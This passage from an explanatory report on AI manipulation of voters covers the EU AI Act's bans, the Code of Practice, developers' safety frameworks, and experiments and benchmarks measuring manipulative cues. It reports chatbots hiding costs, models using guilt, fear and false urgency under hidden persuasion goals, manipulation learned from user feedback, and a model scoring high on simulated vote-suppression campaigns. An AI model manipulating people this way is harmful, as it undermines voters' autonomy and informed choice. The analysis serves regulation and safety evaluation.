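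Subliminal techniques work without people being aware of them. The European Commission's examples include images that flash by too quickly to notice and messages masked by other sounds. The Commission also lists "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. This is subliminal only in a very loose sense, because people could see the other content if they looked.

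Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or personal weaknesses. One example is background audio that makes users anxious. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the ban to influence that people notice but can't resist, so an open attempt to make someone feel guilty could qualify if it were strong enough. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people, for example when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to defraud someone.

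The third condition comes from consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU law from 2005, forbids traders to distort customers' decisions by misleading or pressuring them. If a shop falsely claims that an offer ends tonight, an authority has to show only that the claim was likely to affect the average consumer, not that anyone bought something because of it. The average consumer here means a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The Commission applies this approach to AI, so an authority can act before the distortion has happened. It adds that people must know their options, and the risks and benefits of each, to make an informed decision, and that a minor influence doesn't meet the condition.

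The harm must be significant, and it can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A few bruises wouldn't meet the threshold, but the harm from a chatbot that encourages suicide clearly would. Wider damage to society can add to the harm, though the Commission says the effects on individuals must be significant in each case.

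The causal link requirement excludes harm that the provider or deployer could neither foresee nor control. For example, a chatbot's provider isn't responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in her life unrelated to the chatbot.

### Why "or effect" matters

The Commission proposed a narrower ban in 2021. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* attributes the main changes to amendments by the European Parliament.

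| | 2021 proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Distortion of behaviour | Must be the aim | Can be the aim or the effect |
| People affected | Individuals | Individuals and groups |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, which can also be financial |
| Vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) | Age or disability | Age, disability, or social or economic situation |

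The second row matters most for systems that learn to manipulate. The chatbot learned from readers' approval to leave out the cost of the transport tax, but neither its developer nor the local newspaper aimed to distort anyone's vote. Their lack of intent would have been a strong defence under the 2021 proposal, but the final text allows an authority to rely on the chatbot's effect instead.

However, the second condition still includes the word "purposefully", and a company could argue that a technique nobody chose can't be purposeful. The European Commission rejects this argument. It holds that the system itself can deploy such techniques after learning them from manipulative examples in its training data or from human feedback, and cites Carroll and colleagues in support. It excludes "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures.

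The difference between learned and incidental manipulation resembles the functional notion of intention that Ward and colleagues tried to test. If the newspaper's chatbot stops leaving out the cost once its readers' approval is guaranteed, the omission was a means to approval and hardly incidental. If it leaves out the cost regardless, the case is less clear. The Court of Justice might also disagree with the Commission and give "purposefully" its ordinary meaning, which would remove much of what "or effect" added to the ban.

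### Exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. It too requires material distortion, significant harm and a causal link. But an authority doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique or show that the system appreciably impaired an informed decision. The Commission reasons that people in these groups are already less able to make such decisions and protect themselves.

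Its examples include a toy that offers children virtual praise for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and an algorithm that targets people in poor areas with advertisements for predatory loans. In a political example, a chatbot uses migrants' discontent to push them towards extremist views and violence.

The vulnerability must result from belonging to one of these groups. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely. Article 5(1)(a) may still protect a lonely person if the system uses a manipulative technique. Unintended bias against poor people doesn't automatically count as exploitation, but a company may be breaking the ban if it knows about the bias and the likely harm and does nothing.

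Because of these limits, Article 5(1)(b) may not cover the chatbot that keeps mentioning crowds until an elderly voter decides not to go to the polling station. Her age alone isn't enough, since young people can be afraid of crowds too. The fear would have to come from her age or amount to a disability. An authority would then have to show that she suffered significant harm, and a lost vote isn't one of the main types of harm that the Commission lists.

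### Lawful persuasion and honest mistakes

The Commission excludes "lawful persuasion" from the ban. In its account, a persuader is open about their aims, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them free to judge it. Persuaders may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Manipulation is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Informed consent and compliance with other laws, such as data protection law, make a practice more likely to be lawful.

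The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Example | Within the ban? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A system makes personalised recommendations by a transparent method that users can control | No | Lawful persuasion |
| An advertiser secretly reads people's emotions and offers dearer products when they are most likely to buy | Only if the harm is significant | Hidden, and against their interests |
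| A language course uses subliminal techniques to which learners have knowingly agreed | No | Informed consent |
| A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking | No | No significant harm |
| A wellbeing chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise without rest or water | Yes, if the provider took no adequate precautions | Likely serious injury, even if unintended |

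The language course and the quit-smoking chatbot are both lawful, although they use subliminal techniques. The course is lawful because the learners have agreed to the techniques. The chatbot's users may not have agreed, but it is lawful because the Commission considers the discomfort of quitting temporary and outweighed by the benefit to health.

Ordinary political campaigning fits the Commission's description of persuasion poorly. A campaign leaflet rarely gives voters all the information they need, and a candidate's interests may differ from theirs, but few people would call every such leaflet manipulation. The Commission describes what manipulation "often" involves, so its contrast resembles Cohen's cluster of features more than a definition. An authority can usually avoid deciding whether a leaflet is manipulative, since one that causes no significant harm would be lawful either way.

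Generative AI systems also mislead people by mistake. The Commission considers that a system that makes things up incidentally may not be using deceptive techniques, particularly if the provider has warned users about its limits and built in safeguards against errors. The Commission adds the condition that the system is not intended for or deployed in sensitive contexts, and it names health, education and elections. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary mentions only the warning, which makes the exception look wider than it is.

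A newspaper that offers readers a chatbot for questions about a referendum has deployed it in a sensitive context, so it can't rely on this exception. A general-purpose chatbot that a voter asks about polling day is harder to classify. Even without the exception, a wrong answer about an election would violate the ban only if it met all the other conditions.

### Applying the conditions to the transport-tax chatbot

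Suppose the transport tax is on the ballot in an EU city. As before, the operator has secretly told its chatbot to win support, and the chatbot leaves out the £300 a year.

The operator meets the first condition by using the system in its campaign. It probably meets the second too, because the chatbot has a hidden aim and directs attention away from the cost, which is close to the Commission's "misdirection". The Commission cites a Court of Justice ruling for the principle that accurate information can still mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision. This principle weakens the objection the operator could raise that everything the chatbot told the voter was true.

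The third condition is more open to dispute. The cost is clearly relevant to an informed decision, and learning of it might change an average voter's mind. The operator might reply that newspapers and opposing campaigners had mentioned the £300 many times, so the chatbot hardly impaired anyone's ability to decide. An authority would have to consider what voters were likely to know already, and whether people who ask a chatbot then check other sources.

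The case mostly fails on harm and causation. The voter pays the £300 only if the tax passes, and one vote almost never decides that. An authority could instead consider all the voters the chatbot influenced. If the tax passed by 1,000 votes and the chatbot had moved 600 people from no to yes, the tax would have lost by 200 without the chatbot, because each switched vote changes the margin by two. The authority would need evidence that the chatbot could plausibly decide the result, but not exact figures, since reasonably likely harm is enough.

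The authority would also have to show that paying the tax is a significant harm. £300 a year might be one for a low-income household, but the same household might save more than that in bus fares, and others would gain from cleaner air or shorter journeys. To find harm, the authority would have to decide whether the tax was bad for the people who voted for it, which is close to the question on the ballot and one that few democracies would want a product safety regulator to answer.

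If the chatbot falsely claimed that the tax would end after five years, the authority could easily show deception but would still have to prove significant harm. A notice disclosing the operator's aim would bring the chatbot closer to lawful persuasion, but the Commission doesn't treat disclosure as a complete defence because a deceptive technique may distort behaviour despite a notice.

The result changes if the chatbot asks for money. Suppose it persuades a pensioner to lend the campaign £20,000 of her savings without telling her that the campaign probably can't repay her. The secret instruction and the one-sided answer are much the same, but she now suffers a large loss as a direct result of her decision. An authority would have a good case under Article 5(1)(a), and perhaps under Article 5(1)(b) if the chatbot exploited a weakness due to her age.

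### Objections to the ban

The comparison with the pensioner supports the objection that the harm threshold suits financial and health harms better than effects on opinions or votes. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise observes that profiling voters for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm. The Commission answers in general terms that authorities should read the bans narrowly, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines. Because of the threshold, officials also don't have to judge every misleading campaign message.

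Political cases can sometimes meet the Act's harm requirement. The Act covers harm to "another person", so a fake video that turns voters against a candidate might qualify because it harms the candidate. In its first review of the bans, in May 2026, the European Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents reported from January 2024 to May 2025 and found a significant number of political disinformation campaigns. It thought Article 5 might cover some of the AI systems involved if they met all of its conditions.

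The Act also has a less severe category for "high-risk" systems, which companies may sell if they meet certain requirements. It includes systems intended to influence election outcomes or how people vote. This category probably fits the transport-tax operator better than a ban that depends on harm to individuals. But the Commission had not yet clarified which disinformation systems it covers, and the requirements don't apply yet.

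A second objection is that the Act doesn't define key terms, including "subliminal techniques", "purposefully manipulative" and "significant harm", so it is difficult for a company to know in advance whether it risks a large fine. The Future of Privacy Forum considers some elements highly subjective, such as influence on a person's values and opinions. Open terms are, however, harder to evade than a list of banned tactics, which a developer could avoid by inventing a new one. Courts have made similar terms in consumer law more precise case by case, but that took years of rulings on ordinary sales, and courts have no comparable experience with chatbots that argue about politics.

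The ban also permits covert influence when nobody can show significant harm. It allows the smoking chatbot to influence people without their knowledge, even though the European Commission gives the protection of individual autonomy as a reason for the ban. If secretly steering someone wrongs her even when she benefits, as the autonomy argument holds, the ban does not prevent that wrong. The Commission points out that a practice outside Article 5 can still break other EU laws. Consumer law, for instance, has no threshold of significant harm, so it could cover a chatbot that misled people into buying a £10 subscription. But consumer law concerns commercial decisions, which do not include voting, so other EU laws are among the weakest safeguards when a non-commercial campaign covertly misleads voters.

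The average-person standard is also a problem when a system adapts to each user. Williams and colleagues' chatbot gave harmful advice only to the few simulated users who rewarded it, so an authority that considered only the average user would find little wrong with it. The Commission allows authorities to consider particular individuals when the average is hard to assess. An authority could then apply the ban to such a chatbot if it could find the affected users or obtain records of their conversations.

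This objection may matter less for political opinions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, personalisation added very little to the chatbots' effect, so most of the chatbots' influence would show up in a test on average users.

### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a city council that ran the transport-tax chatbot might face no fine.

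National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, enforce the bans. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. Accounts differ on when their powers began. An earlier article in the Future of Privacy Forum's series gives 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to designate their authorities. The Commission's review and CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* give 2 August 2026.

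The later date fits better with what happened in practice. Member states had still not finished designating their authorities in May 2026, according to the German text of the European Commission's review, *Bericht gemäß Artikel 112 Absatz 1 der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most of the member states the Commission consulted saw no need to change the list of bans yet, and those that responded cited the lack of practical experience. No authority seems to have published a decision under Article 5(1)(a) since then, so the Commission's reading of the ban remains largely untested.

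The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the Act but left the ban on manipulation unchanged. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

The European Commission had explained in its review that Article 5(1)(a) and (b) didn't already cover such systems because they don't manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. A fake nude image can seriously harm someone without changing her behaviour, so it doesn't meet the third condition. Legislators closed this gap by describing the output they wanted to ban, so they didn't have to stretch the definition of manipulation. They could similarly ban undisclosed instructions for chatbots to favour one side in a vote. An authority could then check the system prompt without having to decide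 whether the transport tax would harm anyone.

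## Testing models for harmful manipulation

Article 5 applies to AI systems already on sale or in use. Another part of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess, before release, what their models could do. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose working-group chairs include Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, although following it isn't conclusive evidence.

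### The duty in the Code of Practice

For most risks, signatories follow a set process to decide whether a model poses them. Four risks are on the list regardless of the result: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The Code describes harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting" of large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition covers models that greatly improve these capabilities, particularly if they work through multi-turn conversations and people can't reasonably detect the influence.

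The Code's definition of harmful manipulation includes persuasion as one of the means, whereas the European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 exempt lawful persuasion. The definition relies on the word "distortion" to separate a good argument from a harmful one, but doesn't explain it. Suppose a council's chatbot truthfully sets out the benefits and cost of a transport tax and wins over 10,000 voters. Few people would call that distortion. But a model that does this well could probably also run a one-sided campaign well, and a developer measuring its persuasiveness would get the same result in both cases. Before release, nobody knows who will use the model or for what, which is a good reason to assess persuasion as a whole. Elsewhere, the Code distinguishes persuasion from manipulation, because its list of risky capabilities includes the ability to persuade, but its examples of harmful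 tendencies are only manipulating and deceiving.

A signatory must work out how the harm could happen, test the model with state-of-the-art methods and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The tiers must be based on the model's capabilities, though they may also include measures of how it tends to behave. Manipulation is one of four risks that require tiers. For other risks, the signatory may use different criteria where tiers don't suit. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

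### How Google, OpenAI and Anthropic treat manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the threshold exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably lead to severe harm that would not have occurred without generative AI. Google would then need to make a documented case that its safeguards were adequate before releasing the model to the public. Google recommends weaker protection against theft for such a model than for one that could automate AI research, because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

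Google's framework classes manipulation as misuse, meaning that someone uses a model to cause harm. This doesn't cover the local newspaper's chatbot, which omitted the £300 cost without being told to. The framework has a separate category for models that act against their developers' intentions, but that category's thresholds concern evading human control and accelerating AI research.

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risks in its Preparedness Framework, on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to three and dropped persuasion (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). The company argued that persuasion risks didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds it unconvincing. Shyam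 Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be shifting its approach and no longer treating persuasion as a core risk.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. Harmful manipulation is back on the list of risks in this document. The definition covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, but does not use the word "persuasion". The document sets out tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, and OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. The company believes monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand.

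This argument is plausible for influence operations. The Iranian network of invented journalists was visible in a pattern of accounts and articles that no test conversation would have revealed. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that changes people's minds in conversation, because researchers can test that on volunteers, and monitoring does not protect people who talk to the chatbot before the company notices a problem. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires measurable tiers for this risk. But OpenAI describes the published document as a summary, so what it gives the EU's AI Office may contain more. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version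 in August.

Anthropic also has two documents. Anthropic (2026) covers harmful manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is voluntary, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not for manipulation, and the changes that Anthropic listed up to May 2026 didn't add one. The policy mentions manipulation only in connection with evidence about sabotage. A developer could help to show that its models won't commit sabotage by showing that they have no tendency to deceive or manipulate users.

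| Company | Voluntary safety policy | Document written for regulators | Threshold for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Covers manipulation as misuse | No separate document considered here | One exploratory level, based on changes in beliefs and behaviour |
| OpenAI | Dropped persuasion in 2025 | Covers manipulation | None published |
| Anthropic | No manipulation threshold | Covers manipulation | Tiers |

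The pattern suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic added manipulation to their lists of risks because of the law. Both companies wrote their voluntary policies to address catastrophes, and a shift in public opinion is hard to count as one. One example of severe harm in OpenAI's governance framework is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and chatbots could swing an election without causing either.

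Companies also restrict what customers may do with a model, and these restrictions focus on techniques. Anthropic tests whether Claude refuses to help with influence operations that rely on fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. In simulated conversations that follow the tactics of such operations step by step, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 90%. These scores don't depend on whether the fake personas would have convinced anyone, which is what matters most under Google's threshold.

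### Process harm and outcome harm

Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues proposed in 2024 that manipulation can do harm in two ways. Process harm lies in the manipulation itself, so it occurs even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the person changes a belief or an action and is worse off as a result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, bases its experiments on this distinction.

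If the chatbot tells the voter that rejecting the tax would strand her disabled neighbours and she isn't swayed, she has suffered only process harm. Tonya also suffered only process harm when her friend's guilt trip kept her from going back to an abusive partner. Outcome harm can also occur without process harm, as when someone loses her savings because a friend sincerely recommended a bad investment.

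Process harm alone doesn't violate Article 5, which requires significant harm. But a developer testing an unreleased model has no real outcomes to examine, and researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to find out whether a model would. They can observe the model's behaviour, though. Akbulut and colleagues reasoned that if manipulative tactics predicted changes in people's beliefs, a developer could count the tactics instead of running expensive experiments with people. They tested this by measuring propensity (how often the model uses manipulative cues) separately from efficacy (how far people's beliefs or actions change).

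### Google DeepMind's experiments

The nine studies covered public policy, finance and health. They had 10,101 participants, of whom 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Participants gave their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards, and the rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro.

The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The cards were also one-sided, so the experiments compare a one-sided conversation with a one-sided text. Because Hackenburg and colleagues' control group had no persuasive conversation, the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

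Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3 (£3 in the UK, ₹180 in India) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 or its local equivalent between a safe fund and a risky one, and could stake a real bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements, one more effective but with a higher risk of side effects, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

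A second language model checked the model's replies in the policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups or people
- making the person doubt their surroundings
- making the person doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers checked this judge against 5,401 labels from crowd-workers, as well as labels from experts and their own team.

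The model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue 30.3% of the time when it had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8% of the time when it had only a goal. People read several replies in a conversation, so they are more likely to encounter a cue than the 8.8% figure suggests. If cues occurred independently in each reply, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one when the model had only a goal (1 − 0.912⁵), compared with 84% when it had instructions to manipulate. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures lower.

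The cue rates differed more than threefold, but the outcomes often didn't differ. In the table, "tactics" means the researchers told the model to use the cues, and "goal only" means they didn't.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view grew stronger | Both AI groups above the cards | Tactics above goal only, both above the cards | Goal only below the cards |
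| View flipped to the other side | Both AI groups above the cards | Both AI groups above the cards | Tactics above goal only and the cards |
| Signed a petition or asked for expert advice | Both AI groups above the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gave up or staked money | No clear difference | Both AI groups above the cards | No clear difference |

In public policy, the only domain where cues were counted, the goal-only instruction cut the cue rate by 71% with no detectable loss of influence. The cues may still have had an effect too small to detect, but most of the model's influence must have come from something else. The large persuasion experiments suggest that the number of factual claims may be one source.

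Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when their conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when the model maligned others or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. These correlations are weak evidence of the cues' effects, because the researchers didn't assign cues at random or correct for the number of comparisons. They also had to revise the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The model may even have appealed to fear or guilt because a participant was already resisting.

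The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on medical topics made it stick closely to its instructions. They also point out that the control cards for health, presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive, which makes the model look weaker by comparison.

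Results also differed by country. India differed significantly from the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the US and the UK showed no significant difference. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves to an action or give up money, but their existing views grew stronger less often, so measuring only beliefs would have made them seem harder to influence. None of the three countries is in the EU, so a company that relied on these results to meet its duties there would have to assume that people in the EU respond similarly.

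The efficacy measure counts every change of mind, whether the model caused it with a sound argument or a guilt trip, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". Testing more participants wouldn't remove this limit. None of the eight cues used to measure propensity covers leaving out an important fact, so omitting the £300 would not have counted.

### Tests with simulated users

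Experiments on thousands of people are slow and expensive, and developers release new model versions every few months, so many tests have no human participants. DarkBench looks for manipulative design patterns, such as flattery and attempts to keep users talking, in single replies. PersuSafety checks whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks and how it behaves under pressure. In OpenDeception, models play both sides of a conversation. CogManip and the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework report also use simulated users, and CogManip compares a model's private reasoning with its reply.

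These tests are good for measuring a model's propensity to manipulate. A developer can run the same thousand conversations on two versions of a model and compare how often each uses guilt. The developer can also include scenarios that would be unethical to test on real people, such as a user in a mental health crisis.

Tests with simulated users can't establish whether a real person would have changed her mind. A simulated user is a language model writing what such a person might write, and it may give in sooner than a real voter or hold out longer. It has no savings to lose and can't vote. If the same company trained both models, the simulated user may also be persuaded by exactly the arguments that the tested model tends to produce.

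Tests with simulated users can mismeasure even a model's propensity to manipulate, because its tactics depend on how the other side responds. Akbulut and colleagues also generated artificial conversations about public policy, where cue rates were higher than in the real ones under both instructions. Conversely, a real person might provoke tactics that no simulated user does.

Anthropic encountered these limits when it tested Mythos 5.1. It used a version with little training to refuse harmful requests, to see what the model could do without safeguards. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, hugobowne's outside summary of an earlier round, says that the test has a model run a whole influence operation on simulated social media platforms with moderation, and that one scenario is a campaign to suppress votes. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier for harmful manipulation.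 But Anthropic cautioned that the test appears saturated, meaning that models already score too high for it to distinguish them well, and that it measures performance in a simulation. A high score shows that the model can plan and carry out the steps of a campaign, but not that the campaign would keep any voter at home, which nobody could ethically test on real voters.

### Informed deliberation as a yardstick

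DeliberationBench compares a model's influence on opinions with that of informed group deliberation, because neither the number of cues nor the size of a change in opinion shows whether the change was an improvement. In a deliberative poll, the best-known form of such deliberation, organisers survey a cross-section of the public and give participants balanced briefing material. Participants discuss the subject in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. The change in their answers is a rough guide to what the public would think with more time and information. If conversations with a model move people in a similar direction, its influence is more likely to be benign.

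Suppose average support for the transport tax is 50 out of 100 and falls to 44 after a weekend of deliberation, mostly because people learn what it would cost them. The table gives invented results for three chatbots.

| Chatbot | Support afterwards | Change | Compared with deliberation (−6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the £300 cost | 58 | +8 | Opposite direction |
| Gives the benefits and the cost | 46 | −4 | Same direction, slightly smaller |
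| Tells parents that voting yes would be robbing their children | 44 | −6 | Identical |

The comparison flags the first chatbot, which a count of cues would have missed, and clears the second, even though it changed people's minds. This improves on measuring persuasion alone and doesn't depend on a definition of manipulation. But the third chatbot gets a perfect result by making parents feel guilty, because deliberation can serve as a standard for the conclusions people reach but not for how they reach them.

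Using deliberation as the benchmark has problems too. Whoever writes the briefing material decides which facts matter, so the difficulty of choosing facts neutrally remains, but at an earlier stage. Groups can also talk each other into mistakes. An average would not reveal a flattering chatbot that pushed its users in opposite directions, because the shifts could cancel out. Comparing a model with deliberation on many proposals reduces the effect of one bad briefing, but it requires deliberation to have been organised on each proposal, which is unlikely for a local tax or a recent scandal.

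### Rules on techniques and rules on effects

Since cues and effects don't go together reliably, a rule against manipulative techniques would cover different systems from a rule against large effects on opinion:

| Chatbot | Rule on techniques | Rule on effects |
|---|---|---|
| Uses guilt and false urgency but changes hardly anyone's mind | Covered | Not covered |
| Wins many votes by leaving out the £300, with none of the eight cues | Not covered | Covered |
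| Wins many votes with complete and accurate answers | Not covered | Covered, unless the rule also requires harm |
| Frightens many pensioners into lending their savings | Covered | Covered |

The argument for a rule on manipulative techniques is that they cause process harm, which is harm from the way a person is influenced, whatever the outcome. But developers could comply by training their models to show fewer manipulative cues, which may not reduce the models' influence. In the policy experiments, a version of the model with far fewer cues was about as influential as the one with more.

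A rule on effects is harder to evade in this way, but it would also cover the honest chatbot in the third row. The surest way to comply would be to make models worse at explaining things. To exempt that chatbot, the rule would need a standard for good influence. The standard could be based on harm, which would raise the same difficulties as Article 5 in political cases, or on informed deliberation.

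Article 5 requires both a technique and a harmful effect, so it most clearly covers the last of these four chatbots. The Code gives more weight to effects, because it requires tiers to be based on capabilities and makes measures of tendencies optional. That is defensible for deciding which models need stronger safeguards, since a highly persuasive model deserves attention even if its first customer is honest. It would be a poor basis for a fine, because the honest chatbot and the one that hides the cost could be in the same tier.

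Rules on techniques and rules on effects also need different evidence. An authority could enforce a rule on techniques using transcripts, which the company often has. To enforce a rule on effects, it would need an experiment with a comparison group that hadn't talked with the chatbot. The differences between India and the other two countries suggest that it would also need to repeat the experiment in each country where people use the model.

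## Information integrity: duties of disclosure and duties on platforms

To prove manipulation, an authority must judge either how a chatbot influences people or how far it changes their views, and both are hard to establish. Several EU laws avoid that judgement. Some require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and others require large online services to identify and reduce risks to public debate. Policymakers usually call the aim of such laws information integrity.

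### What information integrity means

The OECD's recommendation on information integrity, adopted in December 2024, defines it as the result of an environment in which people can find accurate, reliable, evidence-based and varied sources, come across different ideas and make informed choices. A 2023 United Nations policy brief used the term more narrowly, for the accuracy, consistency and reliability of information. The UN's Global Principles for Information Integrity, published a year later, are closer to the OECD's view. They call for a pluralistic information space that respects human rights, and their five principles concern public trust, commercial incentives, people's control over what they see, independent media, and transparency and research.

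Pursuing this goal differs from fighting falsehoods. Suppose the council has published the £300 cost of the transport tax only in a scanned document, the local newspaper has closed, and every page that a search engine can read comes from the campaign for the tax. Nobody has written anything false, so a fact-checker has nothing to correct, but voters are badly informed. The council could help by publishing its estimate in a form that search engines can read, and a search company could help by labelling the campaign's pages, without any official having to rule on whether a statement is true.

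Critics object that "information integrity" is too vague to limit officials. A speaker accused of spreading falsehoods can defend herself by showing that what she said is true. If harming information integrity were the offence, an official could object to a true statement because it was unbalanced, poorly sourced or bad for public trust. The parts of the definition can also conflict. Closing an error-prone partisan website might make the available information more accurate but less varied, and the definition offers no way to weigh accuracy against variety.

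Defenders of information integrity as a goal can reply that the OECD and UN texts both tie it to freedom of expression, and that neither creates an offence. This is a good reply if legislators turn the goal into specific duties and enforce only those. The EU has mostly done this, so the details of the duties matter more than the phrase "information integrity".

### Notices and labels under Article 50

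Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, give the integrity of the "information ecosystem" as one of its aims. Three of its duties bear on political influence:

- **Notice:** a provider must design a chatbot so that people know, from the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI.
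- **Marking:** a provider whose system generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it.
- **Labelling:** a deployer must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest.

A provider can skip the notice if the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission allows this only where an average user would have almost no doubt. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant". Companies that break Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. Providers of generative systems already on the market were given extra time, until 2 December, to add the marks (Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

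Content can count as a deepfake whatever its maker intended. A realistic video of an invented person can qualify because such a person could exist, but a video of elephants driving cars can't. Satirists can use a less intrusive label that doesn't spoil the work. People who post deepfakes on social media in a purely personal capacity don't have to label them, but the company that supplied the generator must still mark the file.

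The duty to label text has a wide exception. A publisher can leave out the label if a competent person has reviewed the substance of the text, including its facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A spell-check doesn't count as review. A newspaper could therefore print an AI-written editorial in favour of the transport tax without telling readers that AI wrote it. The exception makes sense if the aim is to ensure that someone answers for the text, but a reviewed editorial can still be one-sided.

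The labelling duty doesn't cover a chatbot's answer that only one user sees, because the operator hasn't published it. A voter who asks a chatbot about a transport tax is still told that she is talking to AI, and the answer she receives carries a hidden mark. Recommender systems that only rank existing posts are exempt from both the notice and the marking duty, so Article 50 does little about influence through the choice of which posts people see.

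The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, a voluntary guide from June 2026, explains how to mark and label such content. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, around 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories must normally use at least two kinds of machine-readable mark, because no single kind is good enough alone, but one is enough for plain text. Text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, needs no watermark. Deployers can use one of three EU icons, which include separate icons for AI-generated and AI-modified content.

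### How watermarks and provenance records work

A text watermark uses choices that make no difference to the reader. After "The weather today was cold and", a language model might equally well write "grey" or "overcast", and normally a random number decides. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Simplified, it works like this:

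1. The model gives each possible next word a probability, as usual.
2. Software combines a secret key with the last few words to calculate a number.
3. That number takes the place of the random number in choosing the next word.
4. Later, a detector that has the key repeats the calculations and counts how often the words in a text agree with them.

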